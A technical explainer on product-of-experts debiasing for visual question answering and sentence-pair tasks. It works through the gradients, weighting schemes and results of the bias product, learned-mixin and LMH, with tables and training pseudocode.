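For the invented "What sport" questions from the previous section, whose answers are tennis, skiing and soccer, the bias-only model learns the training frequencies, *b* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). An untrained main model gives each sport a probability of one third, so the combined prediction is *b*, and the loss starts at 0.64 nats instead of 1.10. The main model can lower the loss further only by using the image.

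The gradient shows how this changes what the main model learns. For a main-model score $z_j$, one training step pushes the score in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = y_j - \hat{p}_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Ordinary training follows the same formula with the main model's own $p_j$ in place of $\hat{p}_j$. At the start, therefore, ordinary training pushes the correct answer's score up by 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, whichever sport it is. With the bias product, the push is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if tennis is correct and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if skiing is.

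These pushes cancel out for a model that ignores the image. Tennis is correct in 80% of the examples, which push its score up by 0.2, and wrong in the other 20%, which push it down by 0.8. Averaged over all the examples, each push comes to 0.16, so the tennis score doesn't change. In ordinary training, the tennis score would get an average upward push of 0.47, and the main model would start to learn the prior at once. The main model can still learn from visual features, because the pushes don't cancel out for them. For example, nearly all the photographs that contain skis push the skiing score up.

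The difference continues later in training. Suppose the main model gives a skiing photograph a 90% probability of skiing and 5% for each of the other sports. Ordinary training would push the skiing score by only 0.1. With the bias product, the combined probability of skiing is only 67%, so the push is 0.33, and the main model has to give skiing an even higher probability to outweigh the bias-only model. For a tennis photograph where the main model also gives the correct answer 90%, the push is only 0.014.

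UpDn makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each answer, so an untrained model gives every answer a probability of 0.5, and ordinary training pushes the correct one by 0.5. With the bias product, the push is again 0.2 for tennis and 0.9 for skiing. The bias-only model sometimes gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, which has no finite logarithm, so Clark and colleagues added a learned amount to all its probabilities.

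### What the ideal main model learns

The loss is lowest when the combined prediction equals the true probability of each answer given the image and the question. The ideal main model must therefore supply whatever the bias-only model lacks:

$$p^*(A) \propto \frac{P(A \mid I, Q)}{b(A)}.$$

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that, for the bias product and several related methods, the ideal main model learns the full prediction divided by the prior.

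In the previous section's example, when visual features that are right 60% of the time point to skiing, the full prediction is 67% tennis, 25% skiing and 8% soccer. Dividing these by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and rescaling gives 20%, 60% and 20%, which is what the features indicate when all three sports are equally common, so the main model now answers "skiing".

If *b* is the exact language prior $P(A \mid Q)$, then by Bayes' rule the ratio is proportional to $P(I \mid A, Q)$, the evidence from the image. A debiased model should use this evidence when nobody knows how common each answer will be at test time. On in-domain photographs with these features, however, "skiing" would be right only 25% of the time, so even a perfect bias product lowers in-domain accuracy unless the images are clear enough to settle the answer.

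The bias-only model for VQA-CP sees only the question type, so the division doesn't remove the part of the prior that comes from the rest of the question, such as the association between bananas and the answer "yellow".

The division can also remove useful information. The opening "How many" indicates that the answer is a number, and the bias-only model learns this along with the popularity of "2". Because the bias-only model gives colours almost no probability for such questions, the combined prediction hardly changes even if the main model gives them a high probability, so training does little to correct the main model's error. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, noticed this risk in a later version of their method. They kept the simpler model at test time only to rule out answers to which it gave extremely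 low probability, and the main model then chose among the rest.

### The assumption behind the product

Clark and colleagues justified multiplying the predictions with a short derivation. They split each example *x* into the biased features $x^b$ (here, the question type) and everything else, $x^{-b}$ (the image and the remaining words). For an answer *c*,

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(c \mid x) &\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b}) \\
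&= p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid c) \\
&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is Bayes' rule. The second assumes that the biased features and the remaining features are independent given the answer, and the third applies Bayes' rule again. The bias-only model estimates $p(c \mid x^b)$. It is hard to remove the bias from the data and train a model of $p(c \mid x^{-b})$ on the result, so the researchers train the product to match the left-hand side and hope that the main model will learn the remaining factor.

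The assumption that the question type and the image are independent given the answer is a strong one. When the answer is "2", an image paired with a "How many" question probably contains two of something, while an image paired with a "What number is" question probably contains a printed 2. The question type therefore provides information about the image even when the answer is known. Clark and colleagues thought the assumption would often fail, and designed learned-mixin's trust weight for cases where the main model can predict that the bias-only model is unreliable.

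The last factor, $p(c)$, is how common an answer is in the whole dataset. Both $p(c \mid x^{-b})$ and $p(c \mid x^b)$ already reflect it, so multiplying them counts it twice unless the product is divided by $p(c)$. The bias product leaves out this division. For VQA, Clark and colleagues left it out deliberately because they wanted the main model to lose its preference for common answers. The main model then has to learn $p(c \mid x^{-b})/p(c)$ for the product to be correct, so answers like "yes" and "2" no longer benefit from being common overall. Clark and colleagues' 2020 method instead gave $p(c)$ its own term in the combined prediction and kept it when the main model answered alone.

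### Where the idea came from

Multiplying distributions long predates VQA. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed modeling complicated data by multiplying the probabilities of many simple models, or experts, and rescaling the result. For sentences, one expert might check that the tenses agree and another that adjectives come in the usual order. Each expert can assign a lot of probability to bad sentences, provided that different experts do so for different ones. The product can be more precise than the best expert, which is impossible for an average.

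Hinton noted that combining experts by a weighted average of their log-probabilities was an old idea. He added a way to train the experts together, so that each could specialise. He also observed that a product of experts learns very little from data it already models well. Debiasing depends on this property, but it trains one expert first, freezes it, and discards it at the end.

Two other groups developed much the same method in 2019 while working on text. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People who wrote contradictions for these datasets often added a "not", so models learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. He and colleagues trained a biased classifier on incomplete information, such as the second sentence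 alone, froze it, and then added its scores to those of a new classifier during training. This method is another form of the bias product and makes the same independence assumption.

Their analysis of the gradient shows that the new classifier learns nothing from an example if the biased classifier is certain of the right answer. If the biased classifier spreads its probability evenly, the new one learns exactly as it would in ordinary training.

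*Simple but Effective Techniques to Reduce Biases* (Karimi Mahabadi and Henderson, 2019) also used a product of experts, but trained both models at the same time. The two could share the network that encodes the sentences, as long as the bias-only model's loss did not update it. On a fact-checking test designed so that a claim's wording alone does not predict the correct label, the product raised the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, from 56.5% to 66.3%.

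A recent method for video models keeps the frozen biased model but replaces the bias product with a reward. In *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied questions about what would have happened in a video of colliding objects if one object had been missing. In 74% of the training questions, a model could get the answer by describing the original video, since the missing object made no difference. They trained a bias model on only these questions and froze it. They then trained the main model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers and for giving probabilities unlike the bias model's. It scored 79.1% on these videos, 14.2 points more than with a standard reinforcement learning method. This shortcut is visual, so the result is not evidence about language priors. The method is also less selective than the bias product, because it pushes the main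 model away from the biased one even where the biased one is right.

### Reweighting the examples instead

Clark and colleagues compared their ensembles with a simpler use of the same bias-only model. This baseline computes the loss from the main model's prediction alone, but multiplies the loss on each example by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct answer. If the bias-only model gives tennis a probability of 0.8 and skiing 0.1, an example whose correct answer is tennis has a weight of 0.2, and one whose correct answer is skiing has a weight of 0.9.

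The bias product also gave 0.2 and 0.9, but the result here is different. Tennis examples are eight times as common as skiing ones, so even at the lower weight they make up 47% of the total. A main model that ignored the image would learn to give tennis 47%, which is a weaker prior than before but still above the third that a weighting that cancelled the prior exactly would leave. The table compares this weight with some alternatives.

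| Weight on each example | Tennis example | Skiing or soccer example | Tennis's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 − *b* | 0.2 | 0.9 | 47% |
| (1 − *b*)² | 0.04 | 0.81 | 16% |
| 1/*b* | 1.25 | 10 | 33% |
| (1 − *b*)/*b* | 0.25 | 9 | 10% |

Karimi Mahabadi and Henderson used the squared weight in a method they called debiased focal loss. The last row is the weighting of Guo and colleagues before smoothing and capping. Only 1/*b* cancels the prior, and Xiong and colleagues point out that it has the same ideal main model as the bias product. But with this weighting, a few rare examples can get very large weights and make training erratic.

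Weighting by 1 − *b* fails when the bias rules out some answers but doesn't determine the correct one. Suppose one kind of question rules out soccer but leaves tennis and skiing equally likely. The bias-only model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.5 every time, so every example gets a weight of 0.5, which is equivalent to ordinary training. Reweighting did poorly for this reason in one of Clark and colleagues' synthetic tests. The bias product did well in that test because it uses the bias-only model's probabilities for all the answers, not just the correct one.

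Reweighting also needs some examples that the biased model gets wrong. If "no" is correct for practically every "is there a" question in the training data, the examples with that answer get weights near zero, and the main model has to learn almost entirely from the few exceptions. The bias product has the same problem. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) added an artificial clue to their training data and found that the product helped less as the clue came closer to always being right.

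Cao and Li (2023) combined both approaches in *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering*, arguing that earlier ensembles penalised mildly biased examples too heavily. They gave a biased model the question with a randomly chosen photograph and checked whether its answer matched the correct one or was close to it in meaning. They reduced the training target by a power of 1 − *b* only for examples that passed this check.

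Although reweighting and the bias product differ in theory, neither raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP by as much as one point in Clark and colleagues' experiments. They do not explain why the product did so little, but one possible cause is the learned amount they added to the bias probabilities. A large amount makes those probabilities more even, which weakens the bias-only model and lets the main model reduce its training loss by learning the prior.

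### Someone has to know the bias in advance

Clark and colleagues' bias-only model for VQA-CP predicts answers from the question type because they knew that the distribution of answers for each type differs between the benchmark's training and test sets. Researchers must identify a bias before they can build such a model, and if they identify only part of it, the method will remove only that part.

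Sanh and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a small, weak model that saw the full input, which they expected to learn the easy patterns and little else. The weak model had 4 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the main model, BERT, had 110 million. On the sentence-pair task, they examined 1,000 training examples that the weak model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted that the second sentence followed from the first and the two shared many words. Both patterns were already known biases in this dataset, and the weak model had learned them without the researchers specifying them.

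Training BERT in a product with the weak model raised its accuracy from 27% to 56% on test pairs in which the two sentences share many words but the second does not follow from the first. On pairs where it does follow, accuracy fell from 98% to 81%. In-domain accuracy fell by about three points.

The weak model must be very weak. When Clark and colleagues tried the two-stage recipe in 2020 with a smaller but capable model in the bias-only role, the main model always did poorly and was sometimes close to random guessing. They thought the smaller model had learned much of the real task, so the main model was avoiding valid ways of solving it. They instead trained both models together, with loss terms that encouraged the smaller one to learn only the simple patterns. This method doesn't require knowing the particular bias, but it assumes that biases are simpler than the real task, which the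 researchers acknowledged isn't guaranteed.

### Examples that the bias solves teach little

A tennis photograph is a good example of what tennis looks like, but the bias product makes little use of it. At the start of training, the average push on the correct answer is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34, about half the 0.67 of ordinary training. Clark and colleagues described this as effectively reducing the amount of training data. They wrote that the main model should ideally still have to solve such examples, but without using the bias. They suspected that this would require control over how a model reaches each answer, which a change to the loss cannot provide.

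The loss of data slowed learning in experiments by He et al., who trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four and their other models for 80 instead of 30. They also tried deleting the examples that the biased classifier got right, which reduced in-domain accuracy considerably more than their own method did.

Sanh and colleagues added the ordinary loss back to the product's loss so that the main model would learn from easy examples again. This recovered about two of the three lost points of in-domain accuracy, but accuracy on the hard pairs fell from 56% to 41%. The ordinary loss also rewards the main model for learning the bias, so some trade-off between the two accuracies seems hard to avoid.

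### A badly calibrated bias-only model

The ideal main model divides by *b*, so any error in *b* carries over to the main model. The bias-only model should therefore be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. When it gives "tennis" a probability of 80%, "tennis" should be the correct answer 80% of the time.

An overconfident bias-only model might give tennis 95% and the other sports 2.5% each when the true figures are still 80%, 10% and 10%. For a photograph whose features point to tennis, again with 60% reliability, the full prediction is 92% tennis and 4% for each of the others. Dividing by the overconfident *b* and rescaling leaves tennis with 24% and skiing and soccer with 38% each. The main model would therefore rank tennis last, even though the features and the prior both favor it and it is usually the correct answer. This mistake might even improve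 the score on a test set where tennis is rare, such as one built like VQA-CP. An underconfident bias-only model instead leaves part of the prior in the main model.

Xiong and colleagues proved two results about this for a choice between two answers.

- Once the calibration error exceeds a certain threshold, the larger it gets, the less often the main model agrees with the prediction that the unbiased features alone would give. The threshold is lower when the correct answers are themselves uncertain.
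- The main model departs from the best in-domain answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than the full prediction does. Overconfidence in the bias-only model can therefore reduce in-domain accuracy too.

They then added a calibration step between the two stages, using either temperature scaling or Dirichlet calibration. Temperature scaling divides all the bias-only model's scores by a single fitted number, while Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible correction to its log-probabilities. On the fact-checking task, the product's accuracy on the harder test set rose from 62.0% without calibration to 63.3% with temperature scaling and 65.9% with Dirichlet calibration. The gains on sentence pairs were smaller, often no larger than the variation between runs. The gains on image classification were inconsistent.

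Xiong and colleagues did not test VQA. The bias-only model for VQA is little more than a table of answer frequencies for 65 question types, so it should be well calibrated on the training data almost automatically. A neural network that reads the whole question could easily be overconfident. Calibration also matters more when annotators often disagree, as they do in VQA.

Calibration did not help learned-mixin on the sentence pairs with many shared words. Its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 63.2% with temperature scaling and to 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration, though accuracy varied by about three points between runs. The theorems do not cover learned-mixin because its trust weight rescales the bias-only model's log-probabilities again for every example. The ideal main model is therefore no longer the full prediction divided by *b*.

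## How does learned-mixin decide how far to trust the biased model?

Learned-mixin gives each training example its own trust weight *g*, a non-negative number that scales the bias-only model's log-probabilities before they are added to the main model's. The main model computes *g* from its internal features, and training adjusts it along with everything else. Clark and colleagues added the weight because the bias product, which relies on the bias-only model equally for every example, went wrong in one of their synthetic tests.

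### A clue that is sometimes random

The test used MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Clark and colleagues added a token to the start of each second sentence as a clue to the label: "0" for "follows", "1" for "contradicts" and "2" for "neither". They added another token to the end as a flag that showed whether the clue was reliable. In 80% of the training examples, the flag was "0" and the clue was right 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the flag was "1" and the clue was random.

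The bias-only model receives the clue but not the flag. The clue indicates the correct class for about 79% of the training set, so the bias-only model always assigns the indicated class a probability of about 79%. The main model receives the flag as well. Under the bias product, its ideal output is the true probability divided by the bias-only model's probability, then rescaled. The table shows this calculation for a main model that can read only these two tokens. Each figure is a probability for the class that the clue indicates.

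| Flag | True probability | Bias-only model | Ideal main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0" (useful clue) | 90% | 79% | 55% |
| "1" (random clue) | 33% | 79% | 6% |

When the flag is "1", the main model must assign the indicated class a probability of only 6% for the combined prediction to be 33%. At test time the main model is used alone, and it still assigns that class a low probability even though there is no biased prediction to offset.

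The real main model also read the sentences, which made the error smaller. In the out-of-distribution test, where the clue was always random, it gave the indicated class an average probability of 22.5% when the flag was "1", whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%. The table also implies the opposite error when the flag is "0", because 55% is too high for a random clue.

Clark and colleagues called this dataset Dependent because it breaks the independence assumption behind the bias product. Even among examples with the same label, the flag changes how likely each clue is.

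Ordinary VQA questions can contain similar flags. "Is this a photo or painting?" opens like a yes/no question, so a bias-only model given only the opening predicts "no". The word "or" shows that "no" will be wrong.

### The formula

Learned-mixin changes the bias product by one factor:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\,\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \text{softplus}(w \cdot h).$$

As before, *p* is the main model's probabilities and *b* is the bias-only model's. The example is *x*, and *h* is the main model's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer scores. During training, the model also learns *w*, a vector of the same length as *h*. The dot product *w·h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, giving a single number that can be positive or negative. Softplus, defined as log(1 + *eᵃ*) for an input *a*, makes that number positive.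 It turns −5 into 0.007, 0 into 0.69 and 5 into 5.007.

Xiong and colleagues write the same method with the bias-only probabilities raised to the power *g*. At *g* = 0, every answer's factor is 1, so the bias-only model has no effect and the main model trains as usual. At *g* = 1, the formula is the bias product. Values in between weaken the bias-only model's influence, and values above 1 strengthen it. Because *g* scales every answer's log-probability equally, it can make the bias-only prediction flatter or sharper but can't change which answer is most probable.

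Softplus keeps *g* from being negative, which would reverse the biased model's ranking of the answers. For the invented "What sport" questions, with *b* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for tennis, skiing and soccer, the biased term alone would give tennis 6% and the other two sports 47% each at *g* = −1. To match the training data, a main model that ignored the image would then have to give tennis 97%, a stronger prior than it would learn from ordinary training.

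Raising *b* to the power *g* and rescaling it is temperature scaling with a separate temperature, 1/*g*, for each example. In principle, *g* could therefore undo a temperature correction made to the bias-only model beforehand. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, such a correction lowered learned-mixin's accuracy on sentence pairs with many shared words but raised it by 0.2 to 2.6 points on the other out-of-distribution test sets.

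### How training sets the weight

No label says how reliable the bias-only model is on a given example. The weight learns this from the ordinary loss on the combined prediction. If *c* is the correct answer, one training step pushes *g* in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \log b_c - \sum_j \hat{p}_j \log b_j.$$

The first term is the bias-only model's log-probability for the correct answer. The second is its average log-probability over all answers, weighted by the combined prediction. So *g* rises when the bias-only model gives the correct answer a higher log-probability than this average, and falls when it gives a lower one.

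For the sports questions, with an untrained main model and *g* = 1, each tennis example pushes *g* up by 0.42 and each skiing or soccer example pushes it down by 1.66. Tennis examples are four times as common as the other two kinds together, so the pushes cancel and *g* stays at 1 on average. But skiing photographs tend to contain snow. If the hidden layer responds to snow, *w* can change so that *g* is lower for snowy photographs and higher for the rest, which lowers the loss.

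On the Dependent data, Clark and colleagues found that the learned weight *g* varied with the flag. It was 0.00 when the clue was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. When the clue was random, the main model therefore had no bias to cancel, and it gave the class the clue indicated an average probability of 34.5%, close to the correct 33%.

A *g* of 1.91 is higher than the frequencies alone justify, since 1.45 is enough to raise the bias-only model's 79% to the correct 90%. One possible reason is that the hidden layer also reflects the meaning of the sentences. When the sentences agree with the clue, a higher *g* makes the combined prediction more confident and lowers the loss further.

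### Why the weight can fall to zero

The training loss depends only on the combined prediction, and the same combined prediction is possible at any *g*, provided that the main model makes up the difference. Its ideal output is

$$p^*(A) \propto \frac{P(A \mid I, Q)}{b(A)^{g}}.$$

Xiong and colleagues point out that learned-mixin therefore does not guarantee, as the bias product does, that an accurate bias-only model leads to an unbiased main model. The table shows the ideal main model for visual features that point to the right sport 60% of the time and to each of the others 20%. The training loss is the same in every row.

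| *g* | Probability of skiing when the features point to skiing | Probability of tennis when the features point to tennis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 81% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% |

At *g* = 0, the main model learns the whole prior and answers "tennis" even when the features point to skiing. At *g* = 1, it relies on the features alone. At *g* = 2, it learns the reverse of the prior and gives skiing and soccer 42% each even when the features point to tennis.

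Because the loss is the same in each row, where *g* ends up depends on the course of training. If the main model learns the prior early, *g* tends to fall. Suppose the main model already gives tennis 80% without using the image. At *g* = 1, the combined prediction counts the prior twice and gives tennis 97%, which is overconfident, and the average push on *g* is −0.35. As *g* falls, the bias-only model supplies less of the prior, so training pushes the main model more strongly to keep the prior itself.

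Clark and colleagues saw this happen on two reading-comprehension datasets. On Adversarial SQuAD, where each passage contains an added sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it, the bias-only model scored sentences by the words they shared with the question. Learned-mixin gave *g* an average value of 0.13. The main model scored 42.25 for overlap with the correct answer, against 42.54 after ordinary training, so debiasing didn't help. On a version of TriviaQA with changed priors, the average *g* was 0.25.

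### The entropy penalty

LMH, or learned-mixin +H, adds a term to the loss that makes a small *g* costly:

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\text{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_j z_j \log z_j.$$

*H* is the entropy of the scaled bias-only prediction. It is largest when all the answers are equally likely and close to zero when one answer has nearly all the probability. The researchers choose the penalty weight λ (which Clark and colleagues also call *w*) before training. The model can lower the penalty by making the scaled prediction sharper, which normally means a larger *g*.

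The next table shows the scaled prediction for the sports questions, its entropy in nats, and how strongly the first training steps push an untrained main model. The last column shows the push on the tennis score, averaged over all the examples.

| *g* | Tennis, skiing, soccer | Entropy | Push on tennis when correct | Push on skiing when correct | Average push on tennis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
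| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 97%, 1.5%, 1.5% | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.98 | −0.17 |

At *g* = 2, skiing starts at 1.5% even when it is the correct answer, so a skiing example has a loss of 4.19 nats instead of the 1.10 of ordinary training. The main model has to give skiing a very high score to compensate, while tennis examples barely change it. On average, training now lowers the score for tennis. A main model that ignored the image would learn to avoid the most common answer, giving tennis 6% and the other two sports 47% each.

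The penalty sets no upper limit on *g*. If the main model could compensate perfectly for any *g*, a larger *g* would always lower the total loss. In practice, a large *g* greatly increases the loss from mistakes and the main model takes time to adapt, which presumably keeps the weight finite. With the penalty, the average *g* rose from 0.13 to 5.16 on Adversarial SQuAD and from 0.25 to 5.01 on TriviaQA. The bias-only model for Adversarial SQuAD gave every word in a sentence the same score. Clark and colleagues suggest that this model was so weak that the main model could tolerate a large multiplier on the bias-only log-probabilities.

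The right λ varies widely between tasks. Clark and colleagues used 0.005 for the Dependent data, 0.36 for VQA-CP and 2.0 for Adversarial SQuAD. They chose these values by accuracy on the test sets and called this an important caveat. In 2020, Clark and colleagues tuned λ on separate out-of-distribution development data for two other tasks and settled on 0.1 for both.

### Results on the three synthetic datasets

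Besides Dependent, Clark and colleagues made two simpler versions of MNLI without a flag. In Indicator, the clue names the correct class 80% of the time. In Excluder, it names the correct class only 3% of the time, so it mostly rules out one class and leaves the other two about equally likely. For each dataset, the table gives accuracy when the clue is random at test time and when it works as it did in training. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained with random clues, which Clark and colleagues treat as an upper bound.

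| Test data | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Bias product | Learned-mixin | LMH | Trained with random clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, random clue | 69.36% | 75.44% | 76.27% | 76.29% | 76.77% | 78.94% |
| Indicator, working clue | 86.49% | 82.74% | 81.32% | 81.35% | 77.65% | 78.94% |
| Excluder, random clue | 68.06% | 70.36% | 77.33% | 77.80% | 77.90% | 78.94% |
| Excluder, working clue | 83.56% | 83.29% | 80.41% | 78.86% | 78.57% | 78.94% |
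| Dependent, random clue | 63.23% | 69.81% | 71.85% | 75.75% | 75.79% | 78.86% |
| Dependent, working clue | 87.90% | 85.50% | 84.98% | 77.70% | 76.65% | 78.86% |

With random clues, learned-mixin and the bias product score almost the same on Indicator. This is expected, because the clue is equally reliable on every example, so there is no reason to vary the weight. On Dependent, learned-mixin is 3.9 points ahead. The clue had lowered the ordinary model's score to 15.6 points below the upper bound, and learned-mixin recovered 80% of this loss, compared with 55% for the bias product.

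Clark and colleagues concluded that the entropy penalty was unnecessary on this data because *g* did not collapse. The penalty added less than half a point to accuracy with random clues, but it had a larger effect in reducing the main model's use of the clue. A model that ignored the clue would get the same score whether the clue was random or working. On Indicator, these two scores differ by 5.1 points for learned-mixin and 0.9 for LMH.

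These datasets suit learned-mixin well because the bias-only model captures the whole artificial bias and, on Dependent, a single token shows when to ignore it. A VQA model, by contrast, has to infer how reliable the bias is from a photograph and the rest of the question.

### The version for VQA

UpDn classifies each possible answer separately as "correct" or "incorrect", so the formula is applied to those two classes for each answer. The bias-only model supplies a probability $b_j$ for answer *j* based on the question type alone. Each example has a single *g*, which applies to all of its answers.

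The code for this survives in later projects. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust VQA*, built on Clark and colleagues' program and kept its learned-mixin loss. In that code, *h* is the product of the processed question and the processed image, a list of 1,024 numbers. With $z_j$ for the main model's score and σ for the sigmoid, the combined probability simplifies to

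$$\hat{p}_j = \sigma\!\left(z_j + g \log\frac{b_j + s}{1 - b_j + s}\right).$$

The softening term *s* is the learned amount that keeps the logarithms finite. It lies between 0 and 1, is the same for every answer, and starts at 0.27. At that value and *g* = 1, a bias-only probability of 0.8 acts like 0.70, and a probability of zero acts like 0.17, so *g* = 1 does not mean quite the same thing in VQA as in the sports example. Restoring the original 0.8 would require *g* = 1.68.

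The following pseudocode summarises the training loop. The table of bias probabilities stays fixed throughout.

```
for each batch of images, questions, question types and target credits:
    h = combine(image, question)            # 1,024 numbers per example
    z = classifier(h)                       # one score per possible answer
    b = bias_table[question_type]           # one probability per answer
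    g = softplus(dot(w, h) + constant)      # one trust weight per example
    s = sigmoid(alpha)                      # one softening term for everything

    bias_score = g * (log(b + s) - log(1 - b + s))
    combined   = sigmoid(z + bias_score)
    bias_only  = sigmoid(bias_score)

    loss    = cross_entropy(combined, credits)   # sum over answers
    penalty = entropy(bias_only)                 # average over answers
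    # both are then averaged over the batch
    adjust the main model, w, constant and alpha
        to reduce loss + 0.36 * penalty

at test time:
    answer = the entry with the highest z
```

In the code, the loss sums the errors over all the answers, but the penalty averages the entropy over them. The entropy of a two-class prediction is at most 0.69 nats, so the penalty can never add more than 0.25 to the total. Most answers never occur with a given question type, so the average mainly reflects how firmly the bias-only model rules out irrelevant answers, such as colours for a "How many" question. A larger *g* makes the model rule these out more firmly, but also strengthens its preference for common answers over rare ones.

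The penalty also applies after softening, so the model can reduce it by shrinking *s*. This works against the softening that may have weakened the plain bias product on VQA-CP.

The test-time line uses neither *g* nor the bias table. But during training, the loss adjusts the main model through both *g* and *z*, so the hidden layer also learns features that predict whether the usual answer is right.

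The method needs only a hidden layer and a table of answer frequencies, so it is easy to transfer to other models. *Compressing And Debiasing Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models for Visual Question Answering* (2022) applied LMH to LXMERT by computing *g* from that model's last hidden representation.

### What the weight does on VQA-CP

Clark and colleagues tested whether *g* tracked the reliability of the bias by comparing it with the bias-only model's expected accuracy on each VQA-CP test question. Expected accuracy is the average credit the model would get if its answer were drawn at random according to its predicted probabilities. For learned-mixin without the penalty, the rank correlation between the two was 0.77, where 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order.

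Some of this correlation probably comes from differences between question types. A random guess is right far more often on a yes/no question than on a "What kind of" question, so even a weight that depended only on the question type might correlate well with expected accuracy.

Clark and colleagues' examples suggest that *g* also varies within a question type. The bias-only model's top answer to "How many" questions is "2". *g* was 5.61 for "How many animals?", where the correct answer was "2", and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the correct answer was "17". The photographs may well explain the difference, since a flock looks different from a pair of animals. However, these examples come from the training data, so the model could also have memorised which questions had unusual answers. "Is this a photo or painting?" had a weight of 0.00, as one would hope.

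LMH raised the weight on all three questions, but much more on "How many birds?" than on "How many animals?". The weights became 5.89 for the animals, 1.95 for the birds and 0.48 for the painting. The penalty makes the bias-only model influence the combined prediction even where it is wrong, so the main model has to favor "17" over "2" more strongly for the combined answer to be "17".

Because *g* depends on the image, it can also add visual information to the combined prediction that the main model's own answer lacks. Suppose that "no" is the correct answer to 90% of the training questions of some type, and that the main model gives "yes" a probability of 90% on all of them. If *g* is 3 for photographs where "no" is correct, the combined prediction gives "no" about 99%. If *g* is close to 0 for the others, the combined prediction gives "yes" about 90%. The training loss is low, and the hidden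 layer must contain visual information for *g* to vary in this way. But *g* is not used at test time, so the main model answers "yes" to all of these questions. It would still score well on a test set where most of the correct answers are "yes".

The loss does not rule out this solution, but Clark and colleagues did not report whether their models came close to it. In *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) found evidence that LMH penalises common answers in a way that has little to do with understanding the question. They trained a version of UpDn whose main model saw the image but not the question. It scored 33.18% on VQA-CP with ordinary training and 43.68% with LMH. This model could not have learned a link between questions and answers, so Han and colleagues attributed LMH's gain mainly to its penalty on the most common training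 answers.

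## What did learned-mixin gain in its first tests, and at what cost?

Learned-mixin raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39% to 49%, and LMH raised it to 52%. The table gives the overall figures Clark and colleagues published in 2019. The two adversarial methods came from other groups and penalise a model when its question features alone are enough to predict the answer.

| Training method | VQA-CP v2 accuracy |
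|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.18% |
| Reweighting | 40.06% |
| Bias product | 39.93% |
| Learned-mixin | 48.69% |
| LMH | 52.05% |
| Adversarial method from 2018 | 41.17% |
| Adversarial method from 2019 | 42.33% |

A problem with saved models later forced a rerun of the paper's own five experiments. The new averages, over eight runs each, were all within 0.2 points of the published ones.

Learned-mixin gained 9.5 points without tuning, although almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions. LMH's further 3.4 points are less certain because the researchers chose its penalty weight λ based on test-set accuracy.

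### Sentence pairs that share words

Clark and colleagues also tried the method on text. In MNLI, shared words are a clue that the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. In HANS, a test set built from templates, the second sentence always reuses words from the first but follows from it only half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

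The bias-only model was a linear classifier with five features, including the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. The table shows the results for BERT, averaged over the three kinds of HANS pair.

| Training method | HANS, second sentence follows | HANS, it does not follow | HANS overall | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.4% | 26.4% | 62.4% | 84.2% |
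| Reweighting | 77.7% | 60.6% | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Bias product | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 98.1% | 29.9% | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| LMH | 96.1% | 36.2% | 66.2% | 84.0% |

Simple reweighting has the best overall score, but the methods' results differ greatly by type of sentence pair. The bias product gained 45 points on pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first and lost 34 on pairs where it does. LMH gained 10 points on the first type and lost 2 on the second. The methods would therefore rank differently on a test set with a different mixture of pairs.

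A flaw in the bias-only model may explain some of the bias product's loss. Clark and colleagues trained it with equal total weight on "follows" and "does not follow", although only about a third of MNLI pairs are "follows". It therefore probably overestimates how likely "follows" is, and the main model learns to underestimate it to compensate. Xiong and colleagues found that a bias-only model with the same features was poorly calibrated on MNLI.

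BERT's scores also varied a lot between runs. With an older recurrent network in place of BERT, no method did much better than chance on HANS. The bias product did best, raising accuracy from 50.6% to 53.7%.

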